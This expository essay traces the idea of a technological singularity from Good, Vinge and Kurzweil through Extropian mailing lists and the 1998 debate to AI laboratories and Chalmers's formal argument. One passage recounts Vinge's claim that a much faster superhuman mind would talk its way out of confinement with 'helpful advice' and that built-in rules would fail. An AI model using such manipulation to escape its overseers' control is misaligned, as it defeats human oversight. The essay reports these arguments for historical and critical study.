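# Belief in a technological singularity: how it spread, what kind of belief it is, and how to judge it

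## What believers in a singularity believe

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world so fast that people living before it cannot foresee what follows. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function has no defined value, and from physics, where it means the centre of a black hole. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave it its present sense in the 1980s. Since the early 1990s, a growing number of people have expected a singularity soon, many of them within their lifetimes.

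Believers in a singularity do not all expect the same thing. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described a runaway growth of machine intelligence. In 1983, Vinge wrote about a limit on what people can foresee. The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his version, best known from a 2005 book, on the accelerating pace of technology. Someone who says they believe in the Singularity may hold one or more of these claims, and evidence for one may give little support to the others.

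### Three claims under one name

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

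The argument takes up a few lines of a long paper, most of which concerns memory, meaning and artificial neural networks. Good answered one objection. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since having children is an easier way to make a human brain. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would not be worth the money, but thought it fairly probable that for double the cost the machine could be ultraintelligent. He gave no basis for that figure. Nor did he defend the step his argument most depends on, which is that a better designer will always be able to make the next improvement. He nevertheless wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a recent refinement, splits Good's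 loop into AI that improves software, AI that improves chip technology and AI that improves chip production, and allows that the loops together might produce an explosion where software alone could not.

Vinge's claim is about how much people can know of the future. In a January 1983 column for *Omni* (excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction under *Singularity*), he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Part of his evidence was that science fiction writers like himself could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To write about an intelligible world more than a century ahead, an author had to put a nuclear war in between. In a 2001 interview, Vinge distinguished his idea from the "essential singularity"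 in human history that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of in the 1950s. Von Neumann was thinking of technological progress in general, while Vinge thought the cause had to be the creation of something smarter than humans.

Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technological progress speeds up without depending on any single decisive machine. Each stage of an evolutionary process, including technology, supplies the methods for the next, so the process accelerates. As it becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more resources, which raises the rate of exponential growth itself. Any one method eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil expected others to replace it. He predicted that the shrinking of transistors, the trend behind Moore's law, would end by 2019 and that another method would take over, as had happened before. He plotted the computing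 speed per thousand dollars of 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He also estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, which would fit about 20,000 years of progress, at the rate of 2000, into the twenty-first century. This is a much bolder claim than the one about computers because progress, unlike calculations per dollar, has no agreed unit.

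In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future period in which change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In his view, growth rates stay finite, and the curve looks vertical only to people who have not enhanced their own minds. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept his earlier date of about 2045 and stressed that the word is a metaphor for people's present inability to comprehend such a radical shift. He reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, which works out to a doubling roughly every sixteen months.

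Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to separate these ideas in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded and which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. He named the schools Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion, and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claims are that advances in technology speed up further advances, that minds smarter than ours would make the future very strange, and that such minds could make still smarter ones. These claims are consistent and support each other.

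The strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone extrapolates Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. On the strong form of Vinge's claim, nobody can make that forecast, because it requires outguessing a superior mind. Yudkowsky gave the example that you must play chess at Deep Blue's level to know where the computer will move. On the strong form of Good's claim, the forecast is too slow, because designers that think at the speed of transistors would make progress faster than Moore's law predicts. Kurzweil rejected the event horizon in 2001 and held that people can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life after the Singularity.

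Each school also has to show something different. Yudkowsky compared the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction in which every improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggers an average of only 0.9 more, the total comes to ten (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) and the process dies out. If the average is above one, the process grows until it meets a physical limit. Falling computer prices don't show which side of that threshold AI research is on. The Singularity Institute suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that required new insight, and doubted that Moore's law would solve it. So someone can firmly believe in Good's explosion and still think Kurzweil's graphs are largely irrelevant.

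### Vinge's essay of 1993

The text that joined these strands was a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He named four routes:

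- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge saw the number of routes as another reason for confidence. But by his own account, all four except the biological one depend largely on better computer hardware, so they are less independent than their number suggests. Hardware had improved steadily for decades, and he based his date largely on this trend. Because he knew that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, he gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

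Estimates of how much hardware a mind requires varied widely. Vinge reported that most participants at an August 1992 workshop thought computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assumed, in which case computers could fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion. Vinge concluded that if the second minority was right, or if the philosophical arguments against machine minds held, the Singularity might never come, and people would have very powerful machines without runaway growth in intelligence. The sign would be hardware performance beginning to level off in the early 2000s.

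If a singularity was possible, though, he thought nobody could prevent it. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a state that forbids the research merely ensures that someone else gets there first. He thought confinement hopeless as well. Imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do: over years of your own time you would surely hit on some "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Building rules into the machine would fare no better, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals. (Both arguments take for granted that the machine wants out, or that rivals will accept the danger, and Vinge did not argue for either at length.)

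He called this sped-up human mind "weak" superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would differ in kind, and he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He wrote several pages about the aftermath, with outcomes ranging from human extinction to something close to immortality, although he had said that all existing models would fail there. "We are the initiators", he wrote, and he argued that people may influence the course of the singularity even if it is certain to happen. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building AI, but he admitted he could not show this, because humans have a long evolutionary history of deadly competition and a mind built from nothing might be kinder.

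### The hypothesis and the belief system

The basic hypothesis is that technology will at some point produce greater-than-human intelligence, and that the world will then change faster than people can foresee. Many believers also expect this to happen by a certain date, hope for it or dread it, belong to a community that shares the expectation, and feel a duty to act on it. These additions form a belief system around the hypothesis, and they vary a lot from author to author.

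| Author | Date | Expected outcome | What people should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Probably before 2001 | Immense value, "although the sign is uncertain" | Build the machine early, since human survival depends on it |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Anything from extinction to a golden age | Try to set good initial conditions |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | About 2045 | Merger with machines; lives as long as one wants | Reflect on what it means for one's own life |
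| Singularity Institute | None given | Not settled in advance | Work to make the consequences good |

People can believe in a singularity without setting a date, feeling a sense of duty, belonging to a movement or sympathizing with the wider culture. The Singularity Institute had a strong sense of duty but set no date. Good gave a date and felt some urgency, but he had no movement around him and found it curious how seldom anyone made his point outside science fiction. Vinge's 1983 column offered little beyond the hypothesis and the word "soon". *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong, describes how its reviewer dismissed "the Singularity group of memes" on seeing Kurzweil's exponential graphs, while still believing that AI was achievable and would affect the world profoundly.

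The meaning of "singularitarian" has shifted in the same way. It first meant someone who believes a singularity is coming, and later someone who works to bring it about or make it safe. Kurzweil used it for anyone who understands the Singularity and has thought through what it means for their own life.

Criticism of the singularity hypothesis is different from criticism of the dates and ways of life that believers attach to it. If a predicted date passes without a singularity, the prediction was wrong, but this weakens the hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis gave reason to expect that date. A good argument for the hypothesis also does not automatically support 2045 as the date, or a life spent preparing for it. Adding such claims cannot make the whole belief more probable, because a singularity by 2045 cannot be more probable than a singularity at some time. Yudkowsky was annoyed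 by people who picked up only the mood, a crowd of nerds awaiting some unspecified huge event, and dismissed the hypothesis as "geek religion" without having encountered any of its premises or conclusions.

### Tools for weighing the belief

A meme is a unit of culture that people copy from one another, such as a tune, a slogan or an idea. The concept draws attention to why an idea spreads, which may have little to do with whether it is true.

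Forecasters distinguish an inside view, which works from the details and causes of the case at hand, from an outside view, which starts from how similar cases turned out. In his essay, Vinge takes an inside view when he extrapolates from hardware. He points to an outside view when he repeats the writer Charles Platt's reminder that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. The similar cases on which an outside view rests are called its reference class. Choosing one is difficult here because the same forecast looks poor among failed technological promises but much less strange among the great transitions in the history of life. Vinge preferred to compare the Singularity with the rise of humankind, a transformation that did happen.

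The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. To update a belief, one multiplies the claim's earlier odds by this ratio. Good was an early advocate of this reasoning, and insisted in his 1965 paper that a rational person should take both initial probabilities and "weights of evidence" into account in every practical inference. According to Gizmodo, he gave the existence of God a small positive probability, because no evidence could raise a probability of zero.

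For example, Vinge predicted in his essay that the idea of the Singularity would spread as the event approached, until it became commonplace. Suppose a reader starts with a 10 per cent probability that a singularity is coming, or odds of 1 to 9, and then sees the belief become popular. Suppose also that this popularity is 90 per cent likely if a singularity is coming and 60 per cent likely if it is not, since exciting ideas often catch on anyway. (These numbers are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the odds to 1.5 to 9 and the probability to about 14 per cent. If popularity were only 30 per cent likely without a singularity, the ratio would be 3 and the probability would rise to 25 per cent. Vinge's prediction comes true in both cases, but it is stronger evidence in the second because the belief would have been less likely to become popular if no singularity were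 coming.

People who study the belief have described it in four ways: as a conclusion to be judged by its arguments, a meme complex (a set of memes that spread better together than apart), a religion in secular form, and an ideology that serves interests and shapes events. These accounts can overlap, since a sound conclusion may also spread like a slogan and make some people rich. They differ on whether the failure of similar past beliefs counts against this one, what the record of predictions and of AI progress shows, and how far people should act on such a belief.

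## How the belief spread from mailing lists to AI laboratories

Vinge's 1983 column appeared in *Omni*, a monthly that mixed popular science with science fiction. He lists it as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* on his website. The column brought the idea to a large audience, but readers who liked it had no obvious place to keep discussing it.

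Vinge let anyone copy, translate and distribute his 1993 essay in any medium, provided they kept the notice he had placed under the title. A server at Carnegie Mellon University's robotics institute holds one copy, *TECHNOLOGICAL SINGULARITY*, and a site of Kurzweil's writings reprints the essay as *What is the Singularity?*. Vinge's bibliography also links to Belarusian and Punjabi translations that people had told him about. Their addresses belong to a web-hosting guide and a discount-code site, so the translations may owe more to companies seeking links to their sites than to interest among readers of those languages.

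### The Extropians and their list

The Extropians were the first organized community to take up the idea. Max More, a British philosophy student who had moved to Los Angeles, and Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. They used the word to mean the opposite of entropy, a system's intelligence, order and capacity to improve. The magazine covered the Singularity alongside life extension, nanotechnology, AI, free-market economics and electronic money, all of them part of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. In 1991, an Extropian who called himself Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" in its original sense.

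*The Subculture*, a chapter of a draft book, describes the group's growth from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred around 1990, when More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute. More recalls in a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress that two graduate students with no money started it. Journalists noticed the group early, and The Observer (1995) put it on the cover of a British Sunday supplement, with some mockery of its hopes for immortality and huge pectoral muscles.

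The Institute added a mailing list, which began in 1991 or 1992. Traffic varied widely. The list's own statistics for about a week in May and June 1994 show 24 messages from 21 people, whereas the archive folder *Extropians* holds 1,633 messages for August 2000. The date stamps in that folder run from 1996 to 2036, so some are plainly wrong. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a recent project to make the archive searchable, began with about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, an average of about 45 messages a day. With the successor list, the collection reaches 256,000 messages over twenty years. The archive doesn't record subscribers who only read, so it cannot show how many people the list reached.

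The record also has a gap of about a year and a half between the two archives, because the old list had technical trouble before its members rebuilt it on a new platform. In June 1999, Yudkowsky believed that nobody had kept five years of early posts, and he compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, replied that he had practically all of them himself and believed at least a couple of others did too, which would mean the early messages were in private collections rather than a public archive.

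The magazine is a little better preserved. Deku-shrub (2017) reported in *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives* having pieced together most of the issues from 1988 to 1996. A commenter, Phil Goetz, then said he had scanned seven more, leaving only the second issue missing. Another reader asked for the scans so that he could put them online, but was still waiting for a reply three months later.

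Sources disagree even on when the Institute ended. In the encyclopedia entry *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Farman (2022) writes that the Institute's dissolution led to the founding of the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. But More signed his message of June 1999 as the Institute's president and advertised its fourth conference. This evidence fits better with the later date of 2006, when the board closed the Institute and declared its mission "essentially completed".

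### The debate of September 1998

The belief met serious criticism inside this first community. In 1998 Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to test the idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version alone. Thirteen did, including More, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin. I. J. Good was invited but did not contribute. Vinge answered each comment, and for two weeks in September anyone on the Extropians list could join in. Hanson arranged for Vinge and the commentators to receive every message with "singularity" in its subject line (*Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, 1998).

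The main dispute was whether people could understand posthumans, meaning the superhuman minds that might come after us. Vinge had told *Wired* in a 1995 interview that things would be "completely unknowable" after the singularity. In his favourite comparison, humans would understand posthumans about as well as goldfish understand humans.

Hal Finney, a programmer who later became one of the first users of Bitcoin, accepted a similar comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. His post is the first of fifteen that Hanson selected for the web (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Finney wrote that insects understand nothing in our sense, but their behaviour contains a working model of the world. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is often correct. Lice and cockroaches do well around people without predicting anything about human culture. He argued that an insect's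 model should be judged by whether it succeeds in the insect's own terms, and it often does. By analogy, humans might predict some simple things about posthumans without understanding most of their mental life.

Hanson rejected the comparison. He denied that minds can be ranked on a single scale, with those at each level unable to understand those above. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, while humans have general language and a growing science of minds, and groups of people already manage systems that no individual could grasp. He expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee with distance, as it always has, with no point where foresight suddenly ends. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many clever people from thinking past a certain point, and asked Vinge to rebuke fans who scolded others for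 trying.

The Australian writer Damien Broderick, who had published a book on the subject the year before, read Vinge more mildly. He thought the Singularity, which he preferred to call "the Spike", was a barrier only to confident anticipation. He borrowed a distinction from Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, between a transcension, in which people become something wholly different, and a prediction horizon, beyond which events are too strange to follow. The two look alike to us only because we are ignorant, and our inability to foresee what will happen is no reason to expect minds that rewrite the laws of physics. Broderick asked whether the whole idea was a cargo-cult delusion. He concluded that it called for hard thinking rather than reverence, since people who put off the analysis would lose any chance to influence the outcome.

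Yudkowsky, still in his teens when the debate began, defended the strongest version. People imagine life after the Singularity using assumptions that rest on evolution, familiar physics and conflicts between mortals, and he thought none of these would survive. He answered the question of what life would be like with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. But he was sure that the Singularity would be good, because he expected superintelligent minds to be better than people at working out what is good. He wrote that he would side with the Singularity if he had to choose between it and humanity.

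These two positions are hard to reconcile. If nobody can know anything about the world after a singularity, nobody has a reason to bring it about in one way rather than another. In his comment, Bostrom thought that some prediction was possible because people would build the first superintelligence and could influence its values, which would largely decide what came next. Within a few years, Yudkowsky was working from this assumption.

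Vinge observed that his earlier audiences had mostly doubted that human-level machines were possible, whereas these critics mostly doubted that superhumans would be unknowable. His intuition still favoured unknowability, but he had no decisive argument for it and retreated to the milder claim that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He could even imagine a superhuman whose conscious mind was no deeper than a person's but drew on extraordinarily good unconscious intuition. On 7 September, Hanson wrote that this mostly satisfied him and turned to the question of timing.

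Hanson criticized a calculation by Yudkowsky, which assumed that computers as capable as human researchers would take two years to double the speed of computers. The faster machines would then need one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after, and so on. The intervals (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ …) add up to four years, at which point computing power becomes infinite. Hanson replied that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how fast hardware improved, and that doubling the number of hardware researchers next year would hardly halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the sum as an illustration of feedback, and that it left out nanotechnology and better thinking. His confidence actually rested on what he thought he could do himself: build a transhuman intelligence within five years, given enough computing power and "the assistance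 of a Manhattan Project".

Other posts questioned whether the Singularity lay in the future. Damien Sullivan argued that in one sense it had already happened, because companies make things, such as a Boeing 747, that no single person fully understands. Mike Lorrey thought it would never arrive, because people see further ahead as they grow more capable. Vinge preferred "singularity" to Lorrey's "horizon" because he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, after which the same "us" might not be there to look back. Asked in effect to place a bet, he ranked a very fast transition through widely distributed computing first. His second choice was that programmers would never learn to manage complexity, so there would be no singularity.

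On 16 September, Hanson gave up. He decided that Vinge's concept amounted to "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge would not defend his views on speed and date as part of it. Hanson had been examining one man's concept to keep the subject from shifting. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, a reply that is evidently his, Yudkowsky wanted instead to discuss the real event, which he thought Vinge had merely noticed. Hanson (1998), in his own message to that thread, quotes Yudkowsky calling Vinge's paradigm correct but too abstract to debate as it stood.

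The debate changed Vinge's wording more than it changed anyone's position. Hanson took part and chose the fifteen posts himself, so they are a poor guide to what the average subscriber thought. They do show that early believers already knew of objections that later critics would raise, including the belief's resemblance to religious prophecy. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) later presented a version of the exchange over 24 pages of an anthology, *The Transhumanist Reader*.

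### Why a mailing list suited the belief

A couple of hundred enthusiasts in one country could hardly have supported a journal, and a local club would have found few members in any city. A mailing list could bring Broderick in Australia, Sandberg in Sweden and Hanson in California into the same argument. Copying was free, and Vinge's notice removed the legal obstacle to it.

Mailing lists also suited the form of the argument. The case for a singularity is a chain of conditional steps, each open to doubt, and is hard to fit into a slogan or a half-page column. On a list, people could quote an opponent line by line and reply at any length, without needing an editor's permission or a degree. Yudkowsky, who had no doctorate or university post, argued on equal terms with an economist and a professor of mathematics.

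Openness made the Extropians' list noisy. In 1993, when its members were posting more each day than the Cypherpunks (a neighbouring list about cryptography), they tried ratings and even quotas to reduce the noise, but one former member judged these measures worse than the noise itself. The list's critics also tended to share some of its premises. Hanson attacked Vinge's conclusions hard, but he accepted that within a century people would probably copy human minds into computers and speed them up. Someone who found that premise absurd had little reason to subscribe, so members tested the details of the belief more severely than its foundations.

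All of this also applied to cryonics, nanotechnology and digital cash, which people discussed on the same list. The mailing list explains how a belief with few, scattered adherents could survive and develop, but not why belief in the Singularity later outgrew the others.

### From a discussion to a movement

In 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. *The Intelligent Universe*, a report on the movement in the magazine *Maisonneuve*, describes the Institute as essentially another mailing list at first, called SL4. The name stood for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale of how much future shock an idea causes. The report describes a small subscriber base drawn from the Extropians and other transhumanist groups, along with a few AI researchers.

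SL4 and the Institute added to the belief a task, which was to work towards the Singularity. Yudkowsky set out this task in his *Singularitarian Principles* of 2000, and at first he wanted to speed the Singularity up. Within about eight months, he began to worry that high intelligence would not by itself make a machine benevolent, and he turned to "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals stay good for people. As a teenager he had promised his allegiance to the Singularity over humanity, but he now ran an organization meant to protect humanity from a harmful Singularity.

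Kurzweil brought fame to the idea. He had published exponential curves in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which, by *Maisonneuve*'s account, did not mention the Singularity, but after 2000 he put the word at the centre of his talks. Yudkowsky would ask him from the audience whether the Singularity was good or bad and what people could do about it, and Kurzweil had no answer. On SL4, Yudkowsky accused him of using the name to promote the view that progress would just continue as it had for a century. Kurzweil nevertheless joined the Institute as an adviser and later became a board member. This connected him to the activists and gave the Institute access to his contacts. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, helped to stabilise the Institute's finances.

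The Singularity Summits, which began at Stanford University in 2006, brought the mailing-list discussion to a public audience. More than 900 people attended the fourth, in New York in 2009. Speakers included the philosopher David Chalmers, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the mathematician Stephen Wolfram, few of whom would have been on SL4. Attendance is a poor measure of belief, though. Giulio Prisco, an Italian transhumanist, flew in to show support after publishing a blog post titled "I am a Singularitarian who does not believe in the Singularity". Jamais Cascio, who had spoken at the 2007 Summit, addressed a rival meeting in a bar seventy blocks away and criticized what he called the "Singularity mythology". *Maisonneuve*'s figure of 6,000 members for the World Transhumanist Association is also a poor measure, because transhumanists need not expect a singularity.

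Much of the discussion then moved from mailing lists to blogs. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote together on *Overcoming Bias* from 2006, and in 2009 Yudkowsky's essays became the foundation of LessWrong, a site where readers could post and vote on each other's writing. Most of these essays were about how to reason well, often with AI in the background. A newcomer could arrive through an interest in probability or psychology and learn about the idea of an intelligence explosion later, whereas a subscriber to SL4 had to be interested in it already. Posts also had permanent addresses, so people could link to an argument instead of repeating it.

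### Into the laboratories

The best-documented route into an AI laboratory leads to DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had formed his expectations about human-level AI around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *The Future Is Extropian* (2025) summarizes an essay by a former administrator of the Extropians list who writes as Axios. Axios says he worked at Peter Voss's AI company from 2001 to 2003 with Voss and a colleague named Legg, who was almost certainly Shane Legg. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Singularity Summit in August 2010, where they met Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first investors.

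The link to OpenAI rests more on testimony. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, its co-founder Sam Altman recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on his blog. In February 2023, he posted that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what human minds can do), helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was in a position to know, but he wrote this when Yudkowsky was calling such companies a mortal danger, and he may have been partly teasing. The post suggests that Yudkowsky had a real influence but doesn't show how large it was, and OpenAI's other founders had their own reasons.

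Claims of a single lineage go further than this evidence supports. The essay by Axios presents Bitcoin, AGI research, the rationalist community around LessWrong and the study of existential risk as products of the Extropian milieu, and hostile critics have traced a similar lineage. Writing on Roots of Progress, More credits people from the community with creating Bitcoin and with having "developed AI and neural nets". They cannot have originated neural networks, since Good was writing about them in 1965 and the main line of research ran through universities. More's report that the novelist Charles Stross drew the ideas for *Accelerando* from years of reading the list is more specific and easier to check. More also notes, a little ruefully, that the Institute came before Silicon Valley gave millions to organizations that grew out of the movement.

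An argument made on the mailing lists and later in an AI laboratory did not necessarily spread from one to the other. In 1998, Max More objected that a superfast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, so the world would not change within days. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made much the same objection in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he uses "the Singularity" as a label for an extreme view that he rejects. Amodei may have met the argument through people who had read the list, or he may equally have thought of it himself, since he trained as a biophysicist and knows how slow experiments are.

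### From "singularity" to "super intelligence"

Believers had doubts about the word "singularity" from the start. In 1998, the Extropian Peter McCluskey suggested "the transcendence" instead, which he thought was less likely to produce silly interpretations. Vinge agreed that the greatest weakness of "singularity" was its hint that something becomes infinite, which he had never meant, but he noted that "transcendence" had religious overtones. Bostrom dropped the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence* (2014), saying that people used it in too many senses and that it had picked up an almost millenarian aura.

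By then the main organisation using the word "singularity" had dropped it. Singularity University, a training venture that had opened at a NASA research centre in 2009, took over the Summit in 2012, and the Singularity Institute removed the word from its name the following year. Laboratories preferred "AGI", a term that came from the same circles. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel chose it for a book title in the early 2000s and credits Legg with suggesting it. The term was more practical because a company can set out to build AGI, and even define it in a contract, while a singularity is something that happens to the world. Laboratories later put "superintelligence" in their names too, with Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025.

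Altman brought the older word back in June 2025 with an essay on his blog, *The Gentle Singularity*. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", he wrote, echoing Vinge's black hole. But he described something close to the reverse of Vinge's wall. In his account, wonders become routine, people adapt, and the curve that looks vertical from below looks flat to those who have climbed it. Lorrey had argued something similar on the Extropians list in 1998, and Kurzweil in 2005. Kurzweil's books are the likelier source, but Altman didn't name one. His version of the singularity is also much harder to disprove than one that ends the human era, because it would feel ordinary to the people living through it.

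The US government has taken up the other term, "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as the Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A few days earlier, Washington had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which Beijing's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo (October 2026), in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. A term from a small mailing list now appears in the names of government initiatives, but its use doesn't show that officials expect an intelligence explosion. The accord deals with internal controls, outside auditors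 and board committees, which an official could want without holding that belief.

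## The first account: a conclusion to be judged by its arguments

Most believers in a singularity would say that their belief rests on an argument, and that the mailing lists and summits where people repeat it have no bearing on whether it is sound. A critic therefore has to name a false premise or a step that doesn't follow. The computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complained that many critics had done neither. They called worries about AI cultish, or a "Rapture of the Nerds", implying that nobody needed to discuss them. Eden had spent years collecting essays and rebuttals from both sides, and he found that critics often attacked film plots instead of serious authors' claims.

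### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the believers' view its most careful form. He took Good's idea of machines that design better machines and divided it into steps, so that an opponent has to say which one fails. He uses three labels. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than any person. "AI++", or superintelligence, surpasses the cleverest person by as much as that person surpasses a mouse. The argument then runs:

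1. People will build AI before long.
2. AI+ will follow soon afterwards.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will soon follow as well.
4. So superintelligence will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades, a much looser timetable than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance by 2100. Like the Singularity Institute, he thought software was the main obstacle and distrusted dates extrapolated from hardware. Someone who expects a singularity within their own lifetime therefore needs a further argument about dates.

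Every line also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources, a ban or a lack of interest. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk and complained, on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that it hedged every premise and left "AI", "AI+" and "AI++" undefined. The paper does define these terms. It also limits the hedge, because a low ceiling on possible intelligence would make a premise false instead of counting as a defeater.

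The qualification still matters for forecasting because, as the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) observed, the likelihood of superintelligence depends on the likelihood of defeaters. Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was that people or the machines themselves would decide not to go ahead. The machines might see no benefit in creating their successors. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) agreed that unwillingness was the most likely defeater but did not think it very likely.

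Chalmers gives two arguments that people can build human-level AI. One is that the brain is a machine, people will be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the result will be AI. The physicist Roger Penrose objects that brains use quantum processes no ordinary computer can carry out. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build machines that use those processes too. The philosopher John Searle objects that a simulated brain need not have a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since a machine that produces superhuman results will change the world whether or not it understands them. He gives more weight to the possibility that a nonphysical mind influences the brain, but sees little evidence for it.

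The other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should produce it faster. This argument is weaker than it looks because, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out, anyone who asks how hard intelligence is to evolve must live where it did evolve, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his later response to commentators, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on brain simulation.

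The step from AI to AI+ rests on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent results. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Programs and learning algorithms usually are extendible, but brain simulation is not, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain. Brain simulation therefore gives the best support for human-level AI but the least direct support for the step to AI+. Chalmers suggests that simulated brains, running fast or in large numbers, would still help people find an extendible method.

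### The premise that does the most work

The step from AI+ to AI++ requires each generation of machines to design a successor that is more intelligent by at least some minimum margin. Chalmers supports this step with his proportionality thesis: when intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent machines rises at least in proportion. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations there are.

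Chalmers names this thesis as the most promising target for an opponent, but he defends it in only a few lines. He suggests that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed the computer and the average person designs nothing important. He also mentions that designers need not proceed in small steps and can go directly to a promising but different kind of mind.

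A parody shows how much the thesis matters. Chalmers reports that a teacher in the audience at Berkeley replaced the machines in the argument with teachers. A superteacher would be better than anyone at training teachers, so it could train still better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen, and one good explanation is that the pupils' brains limit what even an excellent teacher can achieve, so the gains shrink. Good's argument has the same form, so the form alone cannot settle whether an intelligence explosion would follow. Someone who accepts his argument has to show that designing machines is different from training teachers. It may well be, since the designer can enlarge the machine.

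### How fast capability would grow

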